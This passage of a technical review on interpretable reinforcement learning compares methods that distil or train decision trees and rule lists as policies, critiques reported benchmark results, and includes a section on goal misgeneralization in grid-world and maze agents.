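With two actions, a boundary state lies between two clusters and the method works reasonably well. With more actions, a state can lie near several clusters, and its position no longer shows which action the network would take. Qian and Zhao therefore run the network on each boundary state to get its action. They use one boundary state per pair of actions, so *k* actions give k(k − 1)/2 examples. Ms. Pac-Man, with nine actions, yields 36 examples, and Road Runner, with 18, yields 153. A tree for Ms. Pac-Man learns from an average of four examples per action, which is very little for a policy that must play a whole game.

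The successor, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), drops the boundary states. It runs each trained network for 1,000 episodes and trains the copy on every state the network visits. Despite the method's name, the Shapley values no longer influence the copy and only describe which features matter. The method is therefore behavioural cloning and, unlike DAgger, does not collect the network's actions in the states that the copy reaches.

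Qian and colleagues compare decision trees with two simpler kinds of copy. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and takes the action with the highest result. Linear regression computes a single sum and rounds it to the nearest action number. The table shows each copy's return as a percentage of its network's:

| Task | Actions | Network | Tree | Logistic | Linear |
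|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 9 | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 9 | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner | 18 | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner | 18 | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1471.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

Linear regression fails because it treats action numbers as quantities when they are only labels. If similar states require action 2 in some cases and action 8 in others, it may predict action 5, which is wrong in all of them. The trees don't have this problem, and they work as well with 18 actions as with nine. They do worst in Lunar Lander, which has only four actions, probably because a good landing depends on combinations of speed, height and angle. A tree has to test these one at a time, while logistic regression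 can weigh them together.

In Lunar Lander with DQN, the tree chose the same action as the network in 78 percent of states and logistic regression did so in 73 percent, but logistic regression had more than four times the tree's return. It also had nearly twice the return of the network it was copying, so that network can't have been very good. Two other networks were certainly poor models, because A2C, an actor-critic method related to PPO, produced agents that pressed the same button throughout both Atari games. Any copy can match that perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly disregard those results, but they report the others only as percentages of the network's return, so a tree that keeps all of a network's return in Ms. Pac-Man may still be a weak player.

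The Atari trees also depend on a network when they play, because their inputs are 16 numbers that an image-processing network computes from the screen. Nobody knows what these numbers stand for. The printed trees stop at a depth of three, but Qian and colleagues measured the returns with the full trees, whose size they don't report. These results show that trees can take over the final choice among 18 actions without much loss, but not that a short set of rules can play the game from the screen.

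### When the action is a number

When actions are continuous, a rule has to end in a formula instead of a named action. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) builds trees whose tests compare weighted sums of features with a threshold, and puts a linear formula at each leaf. It then merges neighbouring leaves with similar formulas. For the car in the valley, with position *x* and velocity *v*, only two rules remain. One applies a force of 0.8x + 0.4 in certain regions, and the other applies 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 everywhere else. These rules perform as well as the original network.

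When actions are continuous, the rules can nearly match the network, for example by applying a force of 0.50 instead of 0.52. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues therefore measure fidelity as the average squared difference between the two actions. For discrete actions, fidelity counts only exact matches. A smaller average error still didn't always bring a higher return, even with DAgger's rounds of correction, because small deviations can build up until the agent follows a different path.

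### Does a copy explain the network?

If a tree agrees with a network in 78 percent of states, an engineer who consults it wouldn't know in which states it is wrong about the network. Rudin, one of the three researchers behind the maze proof, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Baugh and colleagues cite her to support taking rules directly from a model's weights. Their argument holds only as far as the translation from weights to rules is exact, and translation by thresholding is often inexact.

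Another answer is to use the copy in place of the network, as Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest for their rules. Fidelity then no longer matters, and the Road Runner tree that disagreed with its network in almost half of all states becomes a reasonable candidate, even though it explains the network poorly. However, any return lost in copying now reduces the performance of the policy in use, so the copy needs its own tests. The network serves only to make good rules easier to find, as it did for the Taxi agent.

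*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) goes furthest in this direction, turning a network trained on a small task with a key and a door into a short program in Prolog, a logic programming language. The program plays at least as well as the network, and better after a further search adds rules that raise the return. One extracted rule, for walking to the key, included an unhelpful condition about being next to a door, which could strand an agent that didn't have the key. A person can delete such a condition and measure the effect. The method also calculates a guaranteed limit on how much return the program can lose compared with the network. This calculation requires a complete model of the task and a list of every reachable state, which is practical here because there are only about ten thousand states.

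## Decision trees trained directly in grid worlds

A distilled tree can play worse than its network because training improves the network, but the engineer deploys a tree copied from it. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) avoid this copying in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. Their method, SYMPOL, trains a decision tree directly with PPO and deploys that same tree. The maze theorem showed that a short optimal tree exists when someone supplies a map, but SYMPOL's agents have no map and have to find their trees by trial and error.

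### A tree written as arithmetic

PPO changes a policy in small steps, but a test in a tree can only answer yes or no. SYMPOL first writes the tree as a sum. Take the corridor tree that turns right at a wall, toggles a closed door and otherwise goes forward. Let *w* be 1 if there is a wall ahead and 0 if not, and let *c* be the same for a closed door. The tree is then

w·(turn right) + (1 − w)·c·(toggle) + (1 − w)·(1 − c)·(forward)

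Each product represents one path from the root to a leaf. In any state, exactly one product equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the sum selects a single leaf. Each SYMPOL leaf holds a probability for every action, as PPO requires.

Training also has to find the tests. Each node stores one weight and one threshold for every feature of the observation, and it tests only the feature with the largest weight. If that feature has the value *x* and the threshold *t*, the answer is

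round( σ(x − t) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With *x* at 0.6 and *t* at 0.5, σ(0.1) is about 0.525, which rounds to 1. Moving *t* to 0.51 still gives 1, so the gradient is zero and PPO can't tell which way to move the threshold.

SYMPOL avoids this with the straight-through estimator. The agent acts on the rounded answer, but the program ignores the rounding when it computes gradients and uses the slope of σ instead, here about 0.25. It treats the choice of the largest weight the same way. The tree is therefore crisp from the first step, whereas neural DNF-MT needs thresholding at the end.

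However, the trick moves the approximation into training. In *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) point out that training uses the gradient of a slightly different function from the one that chooses the actions. In reinforcement learning, the resulting errors may add up over many updates.

### Keeping the training steady

Trees are also less stable to train than networks. Changing the test at the root can send most states down different paths, so the agent collects different experience, which changes the next update. Marton and colleagues reduce this problem by increasing the amount of experience collected between updates in steps, up to 128 times its initial size. Small amounts early in training allow quick, exploratory changes, and larger amounts later average out the noise. The batch size, or number of examples used for each gradient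 step, grows at the same rate.

They also apply weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, to the leaves and the weights that select features. This makes it easier for a node to switch to another feature later. They don't apply it to the thresholds, since a small threshold is no better than a large one. As in neural DNF-MT, the critic is an ordinary network.

To check these choices, Marton and colleagues removed them one at a time on five control tasks. They rescaled the scores so that the best version of the method on each task gets 1 and a poor one gets about 0:

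| Version of SYMPOL | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.988 |
| Without weight decay | 0.865 |
| Without growing experience | 0.598 |
| Without growing batches | 0.372 |
| With a tree as the critic too | 0.080 |

The critic matters most. Making it a tree as well cut the average return in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, from 500 to 136. A readable policy may therefore depend on an unreadable network during training, even when it copies nothing from that network.

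### Five MiniGrid tasks

MiniGrid is a collection of small rooms in which an agent turns, walks forward and handles objects. Marton and colleagues used five of its tasks. In Empty-Random, the agent starts at a random place in an empty room and must reach a goal. In DoorKey, it needs a key to open a door on the way. In the two LavaGap tasks, on grids five and seven cells wide, it must pass through the only gap in a strip of lava to reach the goal. DistShift also has lava, but its layout never changes.

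The agent observes a patch of three by three cells, with the object in each cell already identified. The tree and the network receive the same observation, so neither has an advantage in its predicates. An agent that reaches the goal receives

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

and an agent that fails receives nothing. A score near 0.95 therefore means a short route.

Marton and colleagues trained each kind of agent in five runs of a million steps each and tested every trained agent on five episodes. They tried 60 combinations of settings each for SYMPOL and the network. Two of the agents compared with SYMPOL are ordinary distilled trees with at most five or eight tests per path. A third starts as a soft tree, which follows every path at once with different probabilities and weighs all the features at each node. After training, a program reduces each node to a hard test of one feature.

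| Agent | Empty-Random | DoorKey | LavaGap 5 | LavaGap 7 | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL tree | 0.964 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.953 | 0.939 |
| Ordinary network | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.951 | 0.760 | 0.951 |
| Distilled tree, depth 5 | 0.583 | 0.958 | 0.951 | 0.458 | 0.952 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 0.845 | 0.961 | 0.951 | 0.799 | 0.954 |
| Soft tree | 0.966 | 0.959 | 0.839 | 0.953 | 0.954 |
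| Soft tree made hard | 0.662 | 0.654 | 0.262 | 0.381 | 0.932 |

SYMPOL's tree matches the network in three tasks and does much better in the larger LavaGap. It does slightly worse in DistShift, where it takes a longer route. The distilled trees do well in DoorKey, although in the DiPRL experiments VIPER's tree earned much less reward there than the network. The distilled trees do much worse in tasks where the agent starts in a random position or the lava strip is longer.

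A single failed training run out of five could explain the network's lower average of 0.760. A success in this task is worth about 0.95, so the network would get this average by reaching the goal in 20 of its 25 test episodes, and each trained agent played five episodes. Occasional deaths in the lava across several runs could also explain the gap, and Marton and colleagues report only averages, which don't distinguish the two cases. Only SYMPOL was trained with growing batches, so the training schedule may account for some of the difference. The soft tree also scored 0.953, which suggests that the shape of a tree helps in this task, but it did worse than the network in the smaller version.

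The best-supported result is that a single hard tree trained by PPO does about as well as a network in small rooms. Larger rooms are harder. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends DoorKey to a 16-by-16 grid with up to four keys. In the hardest setting, it reports near-optimal returns for only one method, a version of PPO in which symbolic rules guide a network's exploration. None of the 2026 papers on trained trees discussed below tests DoorKey at that size.

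### The gap between the trained and the deployed policy

Marton and colleagues call the return that an agent loses between training and deployment "information loss". They measure it with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread:

d = (average return of the trained policy − average return of the deployed policy) / standard deviation

Values of *d* above 0.8 count as large. Averaged over the five control tasks, *d* was 3.4 for the distilled trees of depth 5, 2.5 for those of depth 8 and 3.1 for the soft trees converted to hard ones. In LunarLander, the spacecraft-landing task, the networks had an average return of 256 at the end of training, while the depth-8 trees distilled from them had an average return of −150.

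For SYMPOL, *d* averaged −0.02. The two policies are the same tree, so there is no gap by design, and any difference comes from testing the tree on different episodes. The average is also close to zero partly because opposite differences cancel. In the task with the car in a valley, *d* was −1.04, meaning that the tree did better in the final test, while in balancing a pendulum it was 0.47. The main finding is the large values for the other methods, though each distilled tree learned from only 25 recorded episodes.

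SYMPOL's trees are fairly small. A full tree of depth 7 has 255 nodes, counting leaves, but many of its tests are redundant. Once a feature is known to be at most 0.5, for example, testing whether it is at most 0.6 adds nothing. After a program removed such tests, the trees had 50.5 nodes on average, or about 25 tests, compared with 60.3 and 291.6 nodes for the two kinds of distilled tree. SYMPOL's average ranged by task from 23 nodes for the car to 79 for the two-jointed arm in Acrobot.

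These sizes come from the control tasks alone. Marton and colleagues give no average for MiniGrid, because finding useless tests there takes more knowledge of the game. For example, a program would need the rule that a cell containing a wall can't also contain lava.

### Why one feature is enough in a grid but not in a landing

The same method performs unevenly on control tasks, where the features are positions, speeds and angles:

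| Task | SYMPOL tree | Ordinary network | Distilled tree, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −72 | −75 |
| Car in a valley | 94 | 95 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −191 | −854 |
| LunarLander | −57 | 241 | −150 |

A return of 200 counts as solving LunarLander, so the tree is far from landing reliably. Each of its tests compares one feature with one number. In a grid, one test can express a complete condition, such as "lava ahead", and the right action often changes abruptly when that condition does. Marton (2026) makes the same argument about tabular data in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, a doctoral thesis that includes the SYMPOL work. A customer's existing loan, balance and age can each affect a credit decision separately, so testing them one at a time loses little.

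Landing depends on combinations of features, as the distilled Lunar Lander trees suggested. Suppose the craft should fire its main engine whenever its falling speed exceeds a tenth of its height. A single test on a weighted sum of speed and height expresses this rule exactly. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs separate tests for whether the height is below 50, below 40, and so on, with a different speed limit for each band. These bands approximate the rule with a staircase, as in the mazes with diagonal boundaries, and a tree of limited depth has room for only a few steps. The car in the valley is easier because the right action depends mostly on one feature, the car's velocity. SYMPOL's tree pushes the car in the direction it is already moving and uses its position mainly to decide how hard to push.

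Panda and colleagues provide a more direct test. Their own method, DTSemNet, encodes a hard tree exactly as a network, so ordinary gradient descent can train it without the straight-through trick. Its nodes test weighted sums of features. They compared it in LunarLander with other trees of depth 5, training five agents of each kind and testing each on 100 episodes:

| Agent | Features per test | How it learns | Return |
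|---|---|---|---|
| DTSemNet | several | exact gradients | 252.5 |
| Ordinary network | | exact gradients | 245 |
| DGT | several | straight-through | 183.6 |
| VIPER | one | copies a network | 86.7 |
| ICCT | one | straight-through | −85 |

DGT and ICCT both use the straight-through trick, but the one whose tree can combine features scores almost 270 points higher. A method with exact gradients scores another 69 points higher. The methods differ in other ways too, so these differences are only rough estimates of what each change contributes. Combining features isn't enough by itself, since Marton and colleagues' soft tree did so and scored only −124.

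A tree can also combine features in its leaves instead of its tests. In a version of LunarLander where the agent sets the engines' thrust as a number, each leaf of ICCT calculates the thrust from a weighted sum of the features. ICCT scored 256 in this version, close to the network's 276. A leaf can't make up for simple tests in this way when the agent must pick from a list of actions.

DTSemNet achieves its performance with trees that are harder to read. Marton and colleagues illustrate this difference in readability with CartPole, where the first test in one of SYMPOL's trees is whether the pole's velocity is at most −0.8. The first test in a soft tree uses a weighted sum of all four features, with weights of −1.14, −0.30, 0.94 and 0.11.

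The other way to land the craft is to use a larger tree. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled a network into a tree of up to 1,024 leaves, which had an average return of 233. The network itself was weak, with a return of only 149. They then tried to shrink such trees by removing the branches the agent visits least, keeping each cut only if the return stayed high enough. In CartPole, six leaves were enough.

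In the version of LunarLander with numerical thrust, the return fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116 leaves, then rose to 206 with 32. A tree with 31 leaves scored only 168. Returns vary so much between episodes that the result at 32 leaves may be partly luck, but it suggests that a compact single-feature tree for landing might exist even where training has not found one.

Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, tries a compromise between the two kinds of test. The tree may combine features, but training rewards it for relying mostly on a few. If ρ_j is feature *j*'s share of the total weight at a node, the effective number of features is

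1 / Σ_j ρ_j²

which is 4 when four features count equally and 1 when a single feature has all the weight. In a small Pac-Man game with 14 features, Yang's method reduced this number from 9.5 to 2.0, and the agent still cleared the map in every test. In CartPole the number fell from 2.9 to 1.6, again with complete success. Yang ran only two seeds per task and calls the evidence preliminary. The tree also remains soft, so a reader still has to combine all the paths to work out what the agent will do.

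### An agent that follows the wall

In DistShift, SYMPOL's agent reached the goal in every run that counted toward its score. But when Marton and colleagues read its tree, they found that the policy amounts to avoiding lava and keeping an empty cell on the agent's left, which makes it follow the wall. The tree contains no rule for seeking the goal. The goal was always in the top right corner during training, so following the wall was enough to reach it.

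This is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Marton and colleagues predicted the failure from the tree before testing for it. When they then moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. In one layout, it walked past the goal immediately to its left and got stuck at the lava.

They retrained the agent on layouts with random positions for the goal and the lava. The new tree has seven tests:

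```
goal on the left?
  yes: turn left
  no:  goal on the right?
         yes: turn right
         no:  wall two cells ahead?
                yes: goal diagonally ahead, on the right?
                       yes: lava on the right?
                              yes: turn left
                              no:  forward
                       no:  goal ahead?
                              yes: forward
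                              no:  turn left
                no:  lava ahead?
                       yes: turn right
                       no:  forward
```

The agent now turns towards a goal beside it. Marton and colleagues report that the agent solves the random layouts and show two examples, but they give no success rate.

Reading the new tree reveals more weaknesses. If the agent has lava on its left, a wall two cells ahead and no goal nearby, it turns left and faces the lava. Unless there is a wall just behind the lava, the last test then makes it turn right, back to its original direction, and it repeats these two turns until time runs out. The agent also responds to the goal only from a neighbouring cell, so in a much larger room it could circle near the walls without finding a goal in the middle. An engineer could add both situations to the training layouts.

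A tree doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. Nothing in the original training distinguished "reach the goal" from "follow the wall", and Marton and colleagues report that networks failed in the same way. When training does contain the right cue, trees may be better at picking it out. In *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal (2024) trained policies that sum the predictions of many trees. In one MiniGrid task, the agent had to fetch a ball of a stated colour in a room that sometimes contained a red box. The trees scored higher than networks whether the box was beside the right ball, beside a wrong one or absent. But a policy made of so many trees is no easier to read than a network.

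An engineer could also have found the flaw by deploying and inspecting a distilled tree instead of SYMPOL's. The distilled trees performed as well as the network in DistShift, scoring 0.952 and 0.954.

### The same confusion inside a network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a similar mistake in an agent whose policy can't be understood just by reading it. The agent is a network with 3.5 million parameters, trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of cells in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the corner.

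To find out when the agent takes each route, Mini and colleagues ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverge. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the outcome from three distances, such as how far the cheese is from the point where the agent has to choose. The model was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese", so the distances explain only part of the behaviour.

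The researchers also inspected 128 channels, which are grids of numbers that the network computes about halfway through, and found 11 that seemed to mark the position of the cheese. To check this, they replaced the values in these 11 channels with those from other mazes. When the other maze had the cheese in a different place, the agent's preferred move at the point where the routes split changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11 percent.

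Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in this layer could send the agent towards a chosen spot. The control was partial, and some places were hard to steer it to. Moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that Mini and colleagues hadn't found.

All this work only partly explained what the maze agent pursues, whereas a person could read the DistShift tree in minutes. But the maze task is much harder. The maze agent works from a picture of a whole maze, while the DistShift agent works from nine cells whose contents are already labelled. A single tree would struggle with the picture because it would need a very large number of leaves to recognise shapes, as Panda and colleagues say of their own trees.

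## Weighted rules and evolved rules

Weighted rules, one of the earlier remedies for conflicts between rules, can also serve as a complete policy. Researchers call such a set an additive rule ensemble because every rule that applies adds its weight to a total. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, give each action its own ensemble of about ten rules. Each action's total estimates the return from taking it, as DQN's outputs do, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. They call this rule-based Q-learning.

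### Adding up a Blackjack hand

Suppose a player holds 20, with no ace that can count as 11, and the dealer shows a 10. The agent can hit (take another card) or stick. For hands without such an ace, Yang and colleagues print ten rules for sticking and nine for hitting. They explain three that apply here:

```
stick: +0.349 if the player has 20 or more
       −0.538 if the dealer shows 9 or 10
              and the player has 8 to 20
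hit:   −0.769 if the player has 17 or more
```

With these three rules alone, sticking totals −0.189 and hitting totals −0.769. The other rules can't reverse that order. Only four more stick rules could apply to a 20, with weights of 0.201, 0.342, −0.262 and −0.044. In the worst case, only the two negative ones apply and sticking totals −0.50. The only other hit rule that could apply has a negative weight, so hitting totals at most −0.77. The agent therefore sticks, which is the right play.

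### How boosting finds a rule

The agent learns from stored past moves, using the same kind of target as DQN. An older copy of the rules supplies the estimate for the next state, so the targets don't shift with every update. Each action's rules have to fit the targets from the moves where the agent took that action.

Boosting builds an ensemble one rule at a time, choosing each rule to reduce the errors that the earlier ones leave. Yang, Le Bodic and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Gradient Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*, show how the usual way of choosing can go wrong. Their example has three data points with targets −10, −6 and 5. The first rule covers the first two points and gets their average, −8, as its weight. The remaining errors are −2, 2 and 5, and there are two candidates for the second rule:

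| Second rule covers | Usual score | Orthogonal score | Predictions after refitting | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third point | 5.00 | 5.00 | −8, −8, 5 | 2.67 |
| Second and third | 4.95 | 5.72 | −10.33, −5.67, 4.67 | 0.11 |

The usual score for a rule is the sum of the errors at the points it covers, divided by the square root of the number of points. The rule for the third point alone scores slightly higher, because a single weight can't fully correct errors of both 2 and 5. But the program can change the first rule's weight afterwards. If the second rule adds 4.67 to two points, the first rule's weight can drop to −10.33, and all three predictions come within 0.34 of their targets.

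Orthogonal gradient boosting takes this later correction into account:

score(q) = |g⊥ · q| / ‖q⊥‖

Here *q* has a 1 for each point the rule covers and a 0 for the rest, and *g* holds the remaining errors. The sign ⊥ marks the part of *q* or *g* that no reweighting of the existing rules could produce. For the second candidate, *q* is (0, 1, 1) and *q*⊥ is (−0.5, 0.5, 1), which has length 1.22, so the score is 7 / 1.22, or 5.72. To reach the same error on used-car data, this method needed 27 rules and conditions in total, and the best alternative needed 46.

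In reinforcement learning the targets keep changing as the agent improves, so an ensemble of fixed size has to replace old rules with new ones. Yang and colleagues remove the rule whose weight is closest to zero and refit the others, then add the rule with the best orthogonal score and refit again. They repeat this as long as the error falls. Of the ten printed stick rules, the one with a weight of −0.044 would be removed first. The conditions are either true or false throughout and only the weights are graded, so the method needs no thresholding at the end.

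A theorem that Yang and colleagues borrow guarantees that such exchanges bring the error close to that of a reference ensemble with k₀ rules, but only if the program can use about k₀(1 + 16/λ²) rules. The number λ measures how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from their best values. If λ is 1, the program needs 17 rules to match even a one-rule reference, so the theorem guarantees nothing for an ensemble of ten.

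### Seven tasks and a badly trained PPO

Yang and colleagues tested the method with ten rules per action and averaged the results of ten runs. In Mountain Car, a version of the car-in-a-valley task, the agent can only push left, push right or coast, and it loses 1 point per step. In Cliff Walking, it crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff. In Postman, it collects and delivers items on a grid.

| Task | Rules | Q-table | DQN | A2C | PPO |
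|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −147.7 | −149.0 | −147.5 | −157.2 | −150.4 |
| Cliff Walking | −13.0 | −13.0 | −13.0 | −14.6 | −101.3 |
| Taxi | −21.5 | 10.6 | 3.3 | none given | −64.1 |
| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Postman, 4×4 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 23.0 | −90.3 | 24.5 |
| Postman, 5×5 | 32.5 | 35.8 | 33.8 | 15.8 | −58.1 |
| Postman, 7×7 | 28.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 2.9 | −91.6 |

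The result for Cliff Walking doesn't depend on the baselines. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, with the cliff between them, and the shortest safe route takes 13 moves: one up, eleven right and one down. No network can score higher than −13, so the rules do at least as well as any network could.

PPO's −101 is a sign of poor tuning. Even the route farthest from the cliff, along the top row, takes only 17 moves. PPO also scored −64 on Taxi, where Baugh and colleagues trained an ordinary network to a return of 7.87. Yang and colleagues took their networks from the standard Stable-Baselines3 library and describe no tuning. Beating this PPO agent is therefore very weak evidence that rules can match a deep policy.

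DQN is a more useful comparison. The rules are about level with it on four tasks, well ahead on the smallest Postman grid and slightly behind on the middle one. On Taxi they are 25 points behind, which contradicts the paper's general claim that the rules match or exceed DQN. The simple Q-table is even harder to beat, with the highest or joint-highest score on five of the seven tasks. The rules lead it slightly on the other two, but the differences are well within the spread between runs.

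The Blackjack scores can't be average returns, since even good play loses slightly on average. They are probably the share of hands won, and the differences are far too small to rank the methods. The Q-table scored 10.6 on Taxi, higher than the average of about 7.9 for the best agents in Baugh and colleagues' tests, perhaps because each run's score comes from only a few trips.

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss on Taxi to the limit of ten rules per action. The form of the observation may also contribute. In the usual version of Taxi, the agent receives one number for the whole situation, and they don't specify whether the rules received anything more. A test such as "below 100" picks out the top row of the grid, but the numbers for a single column fall in five separate ranges, each of which would need its own rule.

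More rules don't always help. On Mountain Car, Yang and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 rules per action. Ten rules per action gave the highest return, but agents with 50 reached the flag most often.

### Rules as the actor

A second paper by Yang, Yang and colleagues, *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), moves the rules into the actor of A2C and uses an ordinary network as the critic. A softmax turns the totals into action probabilities.

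The rules' task is now easier because they only need to express which action is better, without predicting how long the rest of the episode will take. Suppose that in some state of Mountain Car, pushing right leads to a return of −100 and pushing left to −102. Rules that estimate returns need both numbers to within about 1 point to be sure of choosing correctly. An actor's rules can give the two actions totals of 2 and 0, or 52 and 50, because only the difference affects the softmax.

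The critic's advantage, *A*, determines how each total should change after a move. If π(a) is an action's probability, the chosen action's total should rise in proportion to A·(1 − π(a)), and every other total should fall in proportion to A·π(a). For example, if three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent takes the first with an advantage of 2, the desired changes are +0.8, −0.6 and −0.2. Boosting then looks for conditions that group states where an action's total should move in the same direction. Crisp rules can therefore follow a policy gradient, although their conditions can't change gradually.

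Papernotes, a website that summarizes conference papers, lists average returns over ten seeds. Rainbow is an improved version of DQN, and SYMPOL is the tree-training method from the previous section. In the heating tasks, the agent controls the climate of a building with one or five zones, and returns are given in millions.

| Task | Rule actor | DQN | A2C | PPO | Rainbow | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
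| Mountain Car | −132.3 | −135.1 | −157.5 | −150.4 | −137.8 | −200 |
| Acrobot | −87.7 | −112.7 | −98.9 | −82.6 | −89.8 | −80.0 |
| CartPole | 499.1 | 161.0 | 453.5 | 498.7 | 498.5 | 500 |
| Postman | 27.1 | 31.9 | 24.2 | 34.4 | 34.7 | 25.3 |
| Heating, one zone | −1.25 | −1.45 | −1.33 | −1.87 | −1.47 | −1.48 |
| Heating, five zones | −1.46 | −1.88 | −1.98 | −1.68 | −1.60 | −1.59 |

On the seventh task, Blackjack, nearly every method averages −0.06, about what Baugh and colleagues' network achieved when it sampled its actions.

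The heating results are the most interesting because these tasks are closer to a real application than the small grids are. The rule actor leads the next-best method by 6 percent with one zone and 8 percent with five. Nobody knows the best possible return on these tasks, so the lead means little if the baselines are weak. On Postman, for example, the rules' earlier lead over PPO disappeared once PPO worked properly. PPO scored between −92 and 24.5 on the three Postman grids in the 2025 paper, but it scores 34.4 in the 2026 paper, 7 points ahead of the rules.

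SYMPOL's −200 on Mountain Car means its agent never reached the flag within the 200-step limit. Marton and colleagues' own trees solved the version where the agent sets the force as a number, so either the discrete version is harder to explore or SYMPOL needed different settings.

### BASIL: evolving a short list

Weighted rules still rely on estimated returns or advantages. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) uses neither and evaluates each complete policy by how well it plays. A policy is an ordered rule list with a default action, and each condition compares one feature with a threshold from a preset list. BASIL builds its rules from these conditions, whereas the Ms. Pac-Man search chose among handwritten rules.

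The program starts with 200 random policies and plays five episodes with each. It then computes

fitness = average return − λ × (number of conditions)

where λ is a small penalty that favours short policies. To make a new policy, the program can join the first few rules of one successful policy to the later rules of another. It may then change a threshold, a comparison or an action, or add or remove a rule.

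In ordinary evolution, the population tends to fill up with copies of one early success. To prevent this, BASIL keeps an archive, a grid that sorts policies by number of rules and average threshold size. Each cell holds only its fittest policy, so a good five-rule policy can't displace a promising two-rule one. The best policies in the archive become the parents of the next generation.

The second side of the grid is meant to separate policies that behave differently, but two policies can have different thresholds and make exactly the same moves. The policy that BASIL found for Mountain Car shows how:

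```
1. if velocity > 0:                        push right
2. if position is between 0.30 and 0.60
   and velocity > −0.07:                   push left
3. if position > 0.30:                     push right
4. if position < 0.60:                     push left
5. if velocity > −0.03:                    push right
6. otherwise:                              push left
```

The episode ends when the car reaches position 0.5, so line 4 applies whenever the agent reaches it in the list, and lines 5 and 6 never apply. Line 3 never applies either, because the car would have to roll back at top speed while still near the flag, and it can't accelerate that quickly. The list therefore reduces to one rule: push right if the car is moving right, and otherwise push left. Changing the threshold in line 5 would change the policy's place in the archive but not its actions.

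The policy for Acrobot has three rules and seven conditions, and it can be simplified in the same way. The first rule can never apply because it requires the sine of an angle to be below −4. The third gives the same action as the default, so it has no effect. The remaining rule turns the lower joint in the positive direction if it is already turning that way and the upper joint's velocity is below 0.5. In all other states the agent pushes the opposite way. Shahnazari and colleagues nevertheless describe the three rules as distinct behaviours, including steadying the arm near its target, which suggests that readers can miss redundant rules even in a short list.

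For CartPole, the program found a single rule with two conditions: push right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise push left. The scores and training times are:

| Task | BASIL | DQN | BASIL's time | DQN's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | under 4 s | 63 s |
| Mountain Car | −88.7 | −108.2 | under 40 s | 184 s |
| Acrobot | −75.1 | −94.2 | under 90 s | 509 s |

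BASIL's lead over DQN on the last two tasks is less impressive than it looks. Shahnazari and colleagues report DQN's score at the point where it passed the threshold for success (−110 in Mountain Car), and further training might have improved it. On Acrobot, the network in Marton and colleagues' experiments averaged −72, slightly better than BASIL. BASIL's scores also come from one run per task, so they don't show how much results vary across seeds.

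By the paper's own numbers, BASIL needs more experience than DQN, contrary to the paper's claim. In CartPole, it runs five generations of 200 policies for five episodes each, a total of 5,000 episodes, compared with 360 for DQN. In Mountain Car, it needs about 7,000, compared with about 460 for DQN. BASIL finishes sooner because checking a few conditions takes almost no computing time, but that advantage would disappear on a physical machine, where every episode takes time.

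Even so, searching for rules directly produced very short policies. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* instead extracts a program from a trained network. It needed eleven clauses to match the network on Acrobot. It kept about 97 percent of the network's return on CartPole but recovered only part of the return on LunarLander. A good policy for LunarLander has to combine several features, and Shahnazari and colleagues didn't try BASIL on that task.

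### One task and three DQNs

All three papers used the same version of Mountain Car, so their scores can be compared:

| Method | Its rules | The DQN it faced |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based Q-learning | −147.7 | −147.5 |
| Rule actor | −132.3 | −135.1 |
| BASIL | −88.7 | −108.2 |

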